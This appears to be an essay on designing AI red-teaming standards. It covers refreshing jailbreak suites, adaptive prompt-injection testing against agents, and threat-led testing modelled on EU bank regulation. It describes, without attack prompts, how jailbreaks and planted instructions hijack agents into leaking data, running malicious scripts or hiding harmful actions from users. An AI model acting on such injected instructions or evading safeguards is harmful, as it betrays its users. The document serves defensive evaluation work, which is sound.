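An attack that no longer works on one system may still work on another. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reports FAR.AI's tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model. The model refused every plain harmful request, but a jailbreak written for its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, and shared on social media worked unchanged on 100 percent of the requests. Using it took about 15 minutes. A regression test with a single public attack would have caught this weakness before release.

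A developer that runs a closed model can add a filter the same day it learns of an attack. The developer of an open-weight model can't recall copies that people have already downloaded or force anyone to update them. DeepSeek could fix the weakness in its next model or filter requests on its own servers, but the old attack will still work on every unprotected copy of V4-Pro. A company that builds a product on an older open-weight model should therefore test it with attacks from that model's time, even if those attacks look outdated for other models.

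Developers can also undo their own fixes by accident. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) concludes that robustness "moves in both directions between versions" and changes unevenly across kinds of harm. Its testers confirmed 620 harmful replies from Claude Fable 5 and 1,282 from Fable 5.1, although they used half as many attack families on Fable 5.1. The counts depend partly on the number of attempts, but developers can't infer from them that a new version keeps the old one's protections.

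The owner of a suite should move an old attack from the headline score to a regression set instead of deleting it. There, its near-zero success rate is the desired result, and any rise is a warning.

### Ways to refresh a suite

*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, May 2026) compares a good security benchmark to a consumer price index. Statisticians change the basket of goods whose prices they track as people's purchases change, and a benchmark's tasks should likewise change as systems and threats do. The paper is mainly about tests of how well AI agents do security work, such as finding software flaws, but the argument applies equally to attack suites. As a warning, the paper cites datasets from the early 1990s for testing intrusion detectors, which researchers used for more than a decade although they were obsolete within two years.

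The comparison with a price index has limits. A developer has reasons to prepare for a known list of attacks, whereas shoppers don't try to make inflation look low. A price index also weights goods by how much people buy, but weighting attacks by how common they are hides a rare attack that always works, as it does in WDTA's grades. The comparison is therefore more useful for choosing which attacks to include than for deciding how to average their results.

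The simplest way to refresh a suite is on a schedule, as with the monthly question updates in China's standard. Everyone knows which version applies, but a new attack has to wait for the next version, and new versions are sometimes late. MLCommons planned version 1.0 of its jailbreak benchmark for early 2026 but published it in October. A new version can also contain old attacks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) uses known attacks, with the settings that worked best on three models released by January 2025. Because MLCommons keeps the list of attacks private, only authorized reviewers can check how dated it is.

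A standard can instead require an update after certain events, such as the discovery of a new universal jailbreak, a serious incident, or the addition of a capability such as reading email. It could also set a numerical trigger, for example requiring the owner to revise the list once the success rate of fresh attacks is 15 percentage points higher than that of listed ones. The shop's chatbot, with a gap of 31 points, would be well past that threshold. Triggers can prompt updates sooner than a calendar, but most of them work only if someone reports the event. The numerical trigger requires regular spending on fresh attacks, but I would choose it if a standard could have only one.

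Programs can now write much of the new material. *MobileJailBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that operate a simulated phone with 28 apps. Within a release, a program keeps revising how it presents an attack, while the forbidden outcome and the check for it stay fixed. Between releases, another program analyzes agents' failures and writes new tasks. Before admitting a task, the researchers confirm that its automatic check reports no harm on an untouched phone and reports harm once someone has made the forbidden change. They then freeze the set until the next release. Fifty tasks made this way succeeded on the first run 96 percent of the time against one Qwen model and 36 to 82 percent of the time against nine others. New tasks need a separate score because releases only add tasks, and the older ones will pull down the average as models get better at resisting them.

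AutoRISE, a system from Microsoft researchers, goes further by rewriting the attack program itself (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, *AUTORISE*, 2026). A coding agent edits the program, runs it against several models and keeps the changes that raise its score. The score counts novelty and variety as well as success, and the agent can't edit the code that calculates it. The researchers produced two suites of 200 prompts each for $116 in about 15 hours. They developed the Standard suite against weaker models and the Frontier suite against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini.

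| Suite | Success on GPT-5.2 | Success on GPT-5.4 | Success on o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four older public suites, including HarmBench | 0% | 0% | 0–2% |
| AutoRISE Standard | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| AutoRISE Frontier | 8.5% | 12.2% | 26.8% |

The four suites in the first row consist mainly of undisguised harmful requests, so they were never a severe test of safeguards. A buyer who saw only that row might wrongly think that these models were almost unbreakable. The fairest figure for the Frontier suite is the 8.5 percent on GPT-5.2, because the agent didn't practice on that model.

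Abdelnabi and colleagues warn that generated tests can become circular if the model that writes them shares blind spots with the model under test, so they recommend using a variety of models to write the tests. Judging has a similar problem, because GPT-5.2 was both one of AutoRISE's three judges and one of its targets, though an attack needed two votes to count as a success. Individual generated attacks can also be unreliable. When the researchers reran the Frontier prompts, individual successes recurred only about 29 percent of the time on GPT-5.4 and 43 percent on o4-mini, although the overall success rates barely changed.

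### Keeping scores comparable

Scores from a refreshed suite are not comparable with earlier scores. In version 0.5 of the MLCommons benchmark, attacks lowered the average safe rate by 19.8 percentage points, compared with 7.57 points in version 1.0. Between the two versions, MLCommons changed the models (from 39 to 8), the requests (from 1,200 to 264), the attacks and the judge, so the 12-point difference does not show that models became more robust.

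Overlapping the old and new versions of an attack list helps keep results comparable when the list is refreshed. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest keeping a stable set of tasks for comparison over time and adding a live set of recent ones. When the stable set needs replacing, the owner can run both versions on the same systems, with the same judge, before retiring the old one.

Suppose the shop's chatbot scores 40 percent on the old suite in 2025. In 2026, it scores 10 percent on the old suite and 30 percent on the new one. In 2027, it scores 20 percent on the new suite. Someone who joined the two suites' scores into one series would see 40, 10 and 20 and think security got worse in 2027, even though the score on the new suite improved from 30 to 20.

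To put the 2025 score on the new scale, it is tempting to multiply by three, since the new suite's rate was three times the old one's in 2026. That gives 120 percent, which is impossible. It works better to link the odds:

odds = success rate / (1 − success rate)

In 2026, the odds were 0.111 on the old suite and 0.429 on the new one, a ratio of 3.86. Multiplying the 2025 odds of 0.667 by that ratio gives 2.57, or a rate of 72 percent. The comparable series is about 72, 30 and 20 percent.

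This estimate assumes that the new suite is harder by the same factor for every system, but AutoRISE's results show that this assumption can be badly wrong. Against GPT-4.1-mini, 88 percent of the Standard suite's attacks succeeded and 43.5 percent of the Frontier suite's, while against Grok 4 the figures were 21 and 44.5 percent. A link between the suites based on either model would be wrong for the other. The owner should therefore run both versions on several different systems and publish the range of results. If the old systems are still available, running the new suite on them is better than estimating. Developers eventually withdraw closed models, but open-weight models stay the same for as long as someone keeps a copy, so a few of them can serve as fixed reference points for every later version of the suite.

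## Testing with attacks developed for the system at hand

Refreshing a list of attacks makes them newer but doesn't fit them to the system under test. An adaptive test imitates how a fraudster would try to get card numbers from a shop's chatbot. The fraudster will send one message, read the reply and change the next message accordingly, rather than send 500 messages written for other chatbots and then give up.

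### What makes a test adaptive

The tester has to see how the system responds, be free to revise the attack, and have enough tries to improve it. If the shop's testers submit their emails in one batch and get back only a pass rate, they can't learn from near misses. If the test plan fixes the wording in advance, they can't use what they learn. If they get only five tries, they will probably run out while they are still learning.

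A person or a program can revise the attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) describe a loop of proposing attacks, scoring the system's responses and using the most promising attacks to write the next batch. They object that researchers who test this way often run a standard attack program on a small budget and never adjust it to the defense. Such a program reacts to each response, but nobody has considered whether it is the right one for that defense. In their own tests, they chose the method they thought most likely to work against each defense.

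Test results depend on how much feedback the attacker gets and on its budget. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports tests at Google DeepMind in which a group of AI agents attacked another agent in 100 simulated scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood one attacker in 73 percent of scenarios when the attacker couldn't read its reasoning, and in 61 percent when it could. Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model tested, withstood the strongest attacker in 87 percent of scenarios over 150 tries, but in only 66 percent over 320. A standard that asks for "adaptive testing" without specifying access and budget therefore leaves much of the test's difficulty undefined.

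If the same program guides an adaptive attacker's search and decides what counts as a success, the search may find replies that the program wrongly counts as successes. It is safer to separate the two jobs. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) used a language model to rate each attempt from 1 to 10, which measured the attacker's progress. To count successes, they used an automatic check of what the agent had done, such as whether it sent the email. Nasr and colleagues verified all their successful attacks by hand. The shop's testers could use an AI judge to guide the search and count a success only when one of the ten planted card numbers leaks.

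### Why testers should hold some tasks back

Suppose the testers write 200 attack emails, each of which would hijack the chatbot in 10 percent of customer conversations. They try every email on the same 20 conversations and report the best one. If the results are independent, there is a 90 percent chance that at least one email works in six or more of the 20 conversations by luck. The testers would report a success rate of 30 percent or more for an attack whose real rate is 10 percent.

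An attack can also depend on a detail of one conversation, such as a customer's name. Developing attacks on some tasks and scoring them on others deals with both problems. It protects the developer from an exaggerated result and shows whether the weakness is general.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, used this design in an experiment it published in January 2025 with help from the UK AI Security Institute. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests on AgentDojo, a public test bed from ETH Zurich. Each AgentDojo scenario gives an agent an ordinary task from its user and hides a malicious task in the data the agent reads. The scenarios are set in simulations of an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging app Slack and a bank.

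The tested agent ran on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in October 2024. It resisted the previously tested attacks much better than the version before it, so rerunning them would have shown a clear improvement. The red team then developed new attacks for this model on a random subset of the workspace tasks and scored them on held-out workspace tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for the strongest existing attack.

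CAISI then ran the new attacks in the other three environments, where they also succeeded. The red team had not developed the attacks there, so a real attacker may not need to know much about the particular setting. These results still don't show whether the upgrade made Claude harder to hijack overall. Someone would have to put equal effort into developing attacks against the older version to find out.

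CAISI also added malicious tasks that AgentDojo lacked, such as running a program from an untrusted address, copying all of a user's cloud files to a stranger and sending personalized phishing emails. Across five malicious tasks, the average success rate was 57 percent, but some succeeded far more often than others. Running a malicious script succeeded often and would have severe consequences, while stealing large amounts of data succeeded less often but would also do great harm. A report should therefore give the success rate for each task as well as the average.

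### Choosing what to hold back

The right split depends on the threat model. Someone who plants instructions on a web page may never see what a stranger's agent does with them. They can practice on their own copy of the agent, but they get only one try at the stranger's. *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) models this attacker. On one of its two benchmarks, the attacking system learns from 1,600 training cases and 200 validation cases before its memory is frozen. It then gets one query, with no feedback, for each of 200 test cases. The tools that the attacker wants the agent to use in the test cases don't appear in the training cases.

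The shop's fraudster is in a better position because they can email the same chatbot repeatedly and read its answers. A fair test of that threat lets the tester keep revising attacks against the same scenario that is scored. Kurakin and colleagues measured this by counting a scenario as broken if any of up to 320 tries succeeded. Their rates measure something different from CAISI's 81 percent, so the two are not directly comparable.

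Testers also have to decide whether attackers may carry lessons from one scored scenario to the next. Against the strongest attacker, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood attacks in 35 percent of scenarios when the attacker started each one without stored strategies, but in only 5 percent when it could save what had worked and use it in later scenarios. Real attackers learn from one victim to the next, so the lower figure is arguably more realistic. But it depends on the order and number of the scenarios, so a standard meant to produce stable measurements should require testers to freeze the attackers' notes before scoring starts.

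The model on which testers develop attacks matters more than the tasks. Hofer and colleagues found that attacks developed across several tasks carried over to new tasks and environments, but attacks developed on small open-weight models did not carry over to GPT-5. A tester who develops attacks on a smaller substitute and then finds nothing wrong with the real system has probably learned very little about that system.

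### Twelve defenses that had looked strong

CAISI tested one model, but in October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, applied the same idea to 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The defenses add instructions to the prompt, train the model on known attacks, filter inputs or outputs, or plant a hidden signal that an attack should disturb. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

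Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defenses. Two of the prompt-based defenses had let through as little as 1 percent of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but an adaptive search succeeded against them over 95 percent of the time. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, rose from 2 percent with fixed attacks to 96 percent with adaptive ones. PIGuard did somewhat better than the other filters, but adaptive attacks still succeeded against it 71 percent of the time.

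Part of that increase comes from the number of tries, since a search can attack each case many times. But the developers had presented the low rates as evidence of robustness, and a robust defense has to withstand repeated attempts.

Against MELON, one of the defenses with a hidden signal, the search succeeded 76 percent of the time when the attacker wasn't told how the defense worked and 95 percent when the attacker had full knowledge of it. The threat model for a test should therefore state what the attacker knows about the safeguards. Security engineers usually assume that attackers know the design, because designs leak or get published.

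Nasr and colleagues also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios and defenses, the participants together broke every one, while the automated search broke 69 percent. People found attacks in every case the search had missed, so the search could not be trusted when it found no attack. Because the comparison was between hundreds of people and one program, it doesn't show that a typical human tester beats the program.

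The paper notes that its success rates are not necessarily comparable across defenses, because the researchers used different attack methods and also different benchmarks, which they chose to stay close to each defense's original evaluation. PIGuard's 71 percent therefore doesn't show that it is the best of the 12. The results do support the conclusion that near-zero success rates for fixed attacks were almost no help in predicting how these defenses would fare against an attacker who adapts.

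### A public competition with 13 models

Competitions are a way to get many adaptive attackers at once. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a Gray Swan competition that drew 1.8 million attacks on 22 agents. More than 60,000 of the attacks succeeded. Gray Swan later organized a contest on prompt injection with the British institute and several AI companies, and CAISI helped analyze the data. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues report the results in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026).

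Over three weeks, 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models for a share of $40,000 in prizes. In each scenario, the participant controlled one piece of text that an agent would read, such as an email, a code comment or part of a web page. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action without revealing it in its final reply to the user. Participants saw the agent's response to each attempt and asked for a verdict when they thought they had succeeded. The organizers gave the models random names so participants couldn't pick targets by reputation.

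There were 8,648 successes, with at least one against every model.

| Model | Share of attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% |

These are shares of attempts, and the results look much less reassuring as shares of goals. Participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted toward the results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The overall rate also depends on the denominator. Successes made up 3.2 percent of all attempts, but 12.8 percent of the 67,634 attempts that participants submitted for judging. Attempts made just to see what would happen lower the first rate, even though the models are no safer.

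Dziemian and colleagues treat their success rates as an upper bound on what a single injection would achieve in practice. Unlike a typical real attacker, participants could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action to trigger. The organizers had also asked companies to turn off their separate filters. However, participants couldn't build up an attack over several exchanges. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88 percent of the activity, but most models attracted similar numbers of attackers, so the large differences between models are probably real.

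After the contest, the researchers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44 to 81 percent of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1 percent of the time on Sonnet 4.5. Forty-four attacks is a small sample, and participants may have tried the same idea on several models, which would make attacks seem to carry over better than they do. But the pattern held across nearly all the models, and it fits what Hofer and colleagues found with GPT-5.

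This is useful for anyone who maintains a fixed suite, because attacks that broke the strongest model make a demanding first test for weaker ones, while a suite built from attacks on weak models will make a strong model look nearly perfect. Rerunning attacks also changed the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the worst rate in the contest, but against the rerun attacks its rate was 45 percent, better than Qwen3 VL (53 percent) and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51 percent).

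CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends red-teaming competitions because they show what dedicated attackers can find in models that already resist known static attacks. When the competition's results came out, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) announced plans for quarterly updates with new scenarios and the latest models. Gray Swan relaunched its platform in October 2026 with a $300,000 challenge, according to its *Latest News*.

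### Fixed and adaptive results in late 2026

Kurakin and colleagues report that fewer than 1 percent of the attacks from that contest now succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models, and they suggest that human red-teaming may be close to its limit. But rerunning old attacks is a static test, so it can't show what the same people would find if they attacked today's models.

Two reports from November 2026 show how much results from fixed and adaptive attacks can differ. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, gives results for its own model and ten others on a test adapted from AgentDojo, which used one fixed attack message in 949 episodes per model. In the other report, Kurakin and colleagues attacked three of the same models adaptively.

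| Model | Fixed attack: share of episodes hijacked | Adaptive attacker: share of scenarios broken within 320 tries |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.1% | 99% |

The *Beam Model Technical Report* warns against treating a zero as proof of safety, but a regulator who relied on the fixed test would have ranked these three models as the safest of the eleven.

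The gap exaggerates the danger in some respects. The adaptive attackers had many tries at each scenario, and their goals were harmless, such as getting an agent that was booking a tutor to record someone's blood pressure. Kurakin and colleagues chose such goals to test whether a model ignores planted instructions, not just whether it recognizes dangerous ones. A model that logs a stray health reading might still refuse to forward a security code. But an attacker can sometimes combine steps that look harmless separately into a harmful act.

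A smaller test in the same paper came closer to ordinary use. The researchers attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with malicious goals and Google's additional defenses switched on. Their attacker succeeded in 6 of them within 25 tries. In the main test, without those defenses, the same model withstood the strongest attacker in only 1 percent of scenarios. The goals, defenses, budget and attacking model all differed between the tests, so the comparison can't show which of them lowered the attacker's success rate. The difference in results is still a good reason to test the whole product, as the shop's clause requires.

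### The tester's skill

The result of an adaptive test depends on the attacker's skill as well as the system's robustness. Gemini 4 Argon withstood attacks by Gemini 3.6 Flash in all 100 scenarios over 150 tries, but when Argon attacked a copy of itself, it succeeded in 13 scenarios. Hofer and colleagues also found that stronger models wrote better attacks, and that some models with safety training refused to write any. A developer who wanted a clean result could choose a weak attacker.

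This problem affects only clean results. Fixed suites have it too, because a suite is limited by the skill its writers had when they wrote it. The auditor's hidden flaw in the shop's clause gives separate evidence of the tester's skill, but only if the flaw is hard to find. Gemini 3.6 Flash would have passed an easy check, since it broke 83 percent of scenarios when it attacked a copy of itself, yet it found nothing wrong with Argon.

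A large number of successful attacks doesn't prove skill. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment with two automated attack tools. One produced 7,132 working attacks on a small model and the other 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection, then attacked both copies with methods neither had seen. At worst, the copy trained on the larger collection failed in 19 of 40 difficult cases, and the other in 11. The researchers think this is at least partly because the tools kept rewording a few tricks. Forty cases is a small sample, but three of four setups showed the same pattern. Testers should therefore report how many distinct techniques worked, as well as how many attacks.

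### Attackers with unlimited budgets

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a large amount of computing power, because they want to know whether a defense works, not how much computing it takes to break. They argue that nobody should call a defense secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics chips can beat it in a day. That standard is reasonable for a scientific claim about a defense but too strict for the shop, whose fraudster will move on once an attack costs more than a stolen card is worth. Nasr and colleagues themselves accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

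An adaptive test can still limit the attacker's resources. Kurakin's attackers had 320 tries, and participants in Gray Swan's contest had three weeks. The drafter should specify the budget in the threat model, and can set it at 40 hours for a shop's system and much higher for a model that might help someone build a weapon. Testers can also report results at several budgets, as Kurakin and colleagues did at 150 and 320 tries, so that readers concerned with different attackers can use the same test.

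Testers can also do more with a modest budget than they used to. In 2025, people clearly outperformed the automated search. A year later, a program with a few hundred tries per scenario could break models that resist nearly all the contest's old attacks, and a fraudster can rent a capable model as easily as a tester can.

### Comparing scores

If every system faces different attacks, a difference in scores may come from the attacks rather than the systems. The published figures for OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models show how serious this problem can be. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's own results, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives results that Anthropic published alongside its own model.

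| Model | OpenAI's tests: average success of indirect injections | Anthropic's tests: success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

Sol is the least robust of the three in OpenAI's tests and the most robust in Anthropic's. OpenAI's figures are close together, so its ranking may be partly due to chance, but a buyer who saw only one column would choose differently from one who saw only the other.

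Other developers' figures are no easier to compare. VentureBeat found in 2026 that Anthropic published injection results for four kinds of agent use and showed how attack success rose with repeated attempts, while OpenAI gave one score for one kind and Google had published none for the Gemini 3 models. Even a single tester's rankings can differ, as Cisco found when it ran single-message and multi-message tests on the same models.

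A standard can make adaptive scores more comparable by fixing the test conditions instead of the attacks. Every system faces the same attacker, with the same access, budget, scenarios and judge, but the attacker develops new attacks for each system. Kurakin and colleagues did this with seven models and four attackers. Scores varied a lot with the attacker's strength, but the ranking changed much less. Argon always came first, and Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash always took the next two places. The ranking could still change with a very different kind of attacker, because all four attackers were Gemini models.

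In *Divide and Inject* (2026), researchers ran the same adaptive search three times on each of four models, and the standard deviation of the success rate was between 0.7 and 3.8 percentage points. Chance variation of that size could change the order of models with similar scores, but it couldn't produce a gap like the one between 11 and 81 percent.

Tests of this kind are harder for others to repeat. Kurakin and colleagues note that most researchers don't release their attack programs, for fear of misuse, so others can't run them on the next model. An outside auditor may have to rely on logs or on a copy of the program that the tester shares privately.

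### The cost

The hardest objection to answer is that adaptive testing takes a lot of resources. Good human testers are scarce, and automated searches use so much computing that FAR.AI left adaptive attacks out of its minimum standard. Kurakin's design allows up to 320 tries in each of 100 scenarios, or 32,000 attempts per model.

Large developers can afford to test with attacks developed for their own systems. The prizes in Gray Swan's contest came to about 15 cents per attempt, or roughly $3,100 per model, excluding the cost of the platform, staff and models and the time of participants who won nothing. OpenAI has built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, which it can run on each new model without recruiting anyone.

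Small companies have fewer options. Kurakin and colleagues could find only one reproducible open-source attacker for prompt injection, Meta's Prompt Siren. It succeeded in 2 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, while their own attacker succeeded in 6. A company that used Prompt Siren could truthfully say that it had tested adaptively, but it would have missed most of the successful attacks that a better attacker found.

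The shop can save money without weakening the test. It can run a fixed suite first, so that it doesn't pay skilled people to break a system that old attacks already break. It can also start the adaptive work from attacks that succeeded against stronger models, if their owners will share them. Gray Swan gives its full set of attacks only to the British and American government institutes, while AI companies receive the attacks on their own models and on open-weight ones.

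## Dividing testing effort according to current threats

Few companies have the resources to attack every part of a system equally hard, so testers have to decide which attacks to spend time on. A threat-led plan bases that decision on what attackers are doing now.

The company that supplies the shop's chatbot also sells it to hundreds of other shops, so it can pay for 400 hours of testing instead of 40. Its testers collect evidence of current attacks on similar chatbots. They turn the evidence into scenarios, each with an attacker, a way in and a target, such as a fraudster who hides instructions in emails to get card numbers. Then they rank the scenarios by likelihood and damage, divide the hours and computing budget among them, and adjust the split as results come in.

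### Where the evidence comes from

Developers sometimes publish accounts of how people misused their models. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers backed by the Chinese state had used its coding tool to attack about thirty organizations, and it estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) cites this case in describing how Scale AI tests models for cyber misuse, a service the company sells. It recommends testing a model as a coding agent that writes and runs code, because attackers use models that way.

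Developers can report only the misuse they detect on their own services, so they miss attackers who run open-weight models on their own computers. Attackers have good reason to choose these models. In September 2026, Oathout's company sent 1,849 cyber-misuse prompts to six models. The worst result came from an open-weight model, which gave harmful and usable answers to 44 percent of the prompts, while every closed frontier model did so for less than 16 percent. Developers' reports therefore probably understate how much misuse involves open-weight models.

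MITRE, an American nonprofit research organization, runs ATLAS, a public catalog of the techniques attackers use against AI systems, with countermeasures and case studies. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with 16 companies helped add or update more than 45 techniques and 20 case studies, and that MITRE now updates the catalog monthly. MITRE also writes rapid reports on major incidents. In February 2026, its Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) mapped incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to ATLAS and identified the "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. These techniques are good candidates for early testing because blocking one may stop several kinds of attack.

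An ATLAS entry may describe a technique that no criminal has used. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels of evidence. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. A tester could use realized techniques to estimate which attacks are likely, and look among the feasible ones for ideas that attackers haven't used yet. The number of case studies is a poor guide to how common a technique is, since it depends on who contributes. Five of the 16 companies are banks, and several others sell security services.

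MITRE's older catalog, ATT&CK, covers cyberattacks in general. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure among October's additions. That case matters to a developer whose model might help a hacker, but much less to the supplier of a shop chatbot.

Other sources have their own biases. Public incident databases depend heavily on press coverage and voluntary reports, so a chatbot that insults a customer is more likely to get an entry than one that quietly forwards card numbers. Bounty hunters look for the flaws that pay, and nondisclosure agreements keep many of their findings private. Government institutes can often see material that companies won't publish, but much of their own testing measures what models could do, which suggests what attackers may try next rather than what they are doing today. For example, Oathout and colleagues cite the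 UK AI Security Institute's finding that models completed 9 percent of apprentice-level cyber tasks in late 2023 and 50 percent two years later.

All counts of real attacks share one problem, which is that they include only the attacks someone noticed. Imagine that shops report 50 jailbreaks and 5 prompt injections in a year. Customers like to post screenshots of a jailbroken chatbot, so perhaps half of the jailbreaks come to light. A hijacked chatbot may give its user a normal reply, so perhaps only 5 percent of injections do. The estimated totals are

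reported attacks / share noticed = 50 / 0.5 = 100 jailbreaks, and 5 / 0.05 = 100 injections

A plan based on the raw counts would give jailbreaks ten times as many hours as injections, although the two are equally common. Any correction for unnoticed attacks is very uncertain, because nobody knows what share of attacks is noticed. Five reported injections would mean 250 actual ones if 2 percent were noticed, but 50 if 10 percent were. Testers should at least ask which attacks would leave no trace, and rank those higher than they would from the reports alone.

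### How the EU tests its banks

European financial regulators already run a system of this kind. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires the most important banks and other financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing. Testers attack a firm's live systems as its likely attackers would, and the staff who defend those systems don't know about the test. The legal rules follow TIBER-EU, a framework for such tests that the European Central Bank (ECB) published in 2018. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) describes the law as the "what" and the framework, which isn't binding, as the "how".

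The regime is goal-based in its treatment of attacks, since neither document lists attacks that every bank must face. But it has very detailed rules about the testing process, most of them in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025).

The bank hires an outside intelligence provider for each test. The provider's team must include a manager with at least five years' experience in threat intelligence, and the team can't report to the testers even if both work for the same company. The team typically spends about four weeks studying which attackers might target the bank and what they could find out about it. It then proposes scenarios with different attackers and methods. The scenarios must cover every critical function in the test.

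The bank's test leader chooses at least three of the scenarios, after hearing from the intelligence provider, the testers and the authority's test managers. The authority must approve the intelligence report that contains them. This makes it hard for a bank to choose only attackers it knows it can beat, although the bank still chooses first.

The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) allows at most one scenario to depart from current threats. It calls this "scenario-X" and suggests using it for methods that nobody has seen yet but that experts expect. This lets testers look beyond past incidents while keeping speculative attacks from dominating the test.

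Active testing lasts at least 12 weeks. The testers report progress every week, and both the bank's test leader and the test managers must approve any change to the plan. If the testers get stuck, the bank can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so they can test the later stages of an attack without spending weeks on the first.

The test has no pass or fail result. The bank must give the authority a summary of the findings and a plan to fix them, including the root cause of each. The authority then issues an attestation. The model text in the ECB's guidance on attestations, *TIBER-EU* (2025), confirms that the test met the requirements, not that the bank is secure. If a test doesn't meet them, the ECB can refuse the attestation or require the bank to repeat the test.

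Banks must do this at least every three years, unless the authority changes the interval. FMA's *DORA*, a page from Austria's financial regulator, lists other tests that banks do in between, at least once a year for critical systems, with further tests after major changes or incidents.

### What carries over to AI models

An AI standard could copy most of the process for choosing scenarios. The shop's supplier could hire an outsider to describe current attackers, let an auditor reject a selection that is too easy, and reserve one scenario for a new method. Leg-ups would also be useful: if a filter blocks everything the testers send to the chatbot, the supplier can give them an unfiltered copy to find out what would happen if someone got past the filter. The results should list successes on that copy separately, because a real attacker would still have to get past the filter.

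DORA also allows firms that rely on the same technology supplier to pool their tests. Hundreds of shops that use the same chatbot could do likewise, each paying a small part of the cost of an adaptive test. Each shop would still have to test whatever it had changed itself, such as its own instructions and records.

The three-year interval doesn't suit AI, because a developer may replace a model several times in that period. Testing after major changes works much better. Secrecy is less important for testing refusals, since there are no staff who could warn each other, but it still matters for testing the people who monitor the service. Testers can also usually attack a copy of an AI system, which avoids much of the risk that banks take by testing live systems.

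A regulator that wants to keep dangerous models off the market needs a pass mark, which the tests for banks don't have. A bank keeps operating while it fixes the problems that testers found, but a developer that finds a universal jailbreak for biological weapons should fix it before releasing the model.

The supply of skilled people may be the tightest constraint. Malta's financial regulator, the MFSA, quotes complaints in *Comparing the TIBER EU Framework with Other Established Non EU TLPT Frameworks* (2026) that the requirements for testers and intelligence providers are too strict for such a small market. It also cites a Bank of Italy paper from May 2026 that found a shortage of skilled professionals. The shortage is probably worse in AI. *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (Nichols, Nevo and Greaves, 2025) describes the knowledge needed to red-team agents as rare and quick to become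 obsolete, and calls for companies to share threat intelligence specific to AI.

### Dividing 400 hours

The supplier's testers sort the attacks on their chatbot into four families. Of their 400 hours, they set aside 60 (15 percent) for known attacks, 260 (65 percent) for fresh attacks, and 80 (20 percent) for methods the team has never tried. They divide the 260 hours among the families in proportion to each family's likelihood times its severity. The three percentages are a judgment. A supplier that changes its chatbot every week might want more time for known attacks, and one with a new kind of product might want more for untried methods.

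For likelihood, the testers estimate the chance that someone will try the attack within a year. They leave out the chance that it will succeed, because the test is meant to measure that. All the figures here are invented.

| Attack family | Chance of an attempt within a year | Loss if it works | Chance × loss | Hours on known attacks | Hours on fresh attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks typed into the chat | 90% | $100,000 | $90,000 | 15 | 90 |
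| Instructions hidden in emails | 50% | $200,000 | $100,000 | 15 | 100 |
| Posing as another customer | 40% | $100,000 | $40,000 | 15 | 40 |
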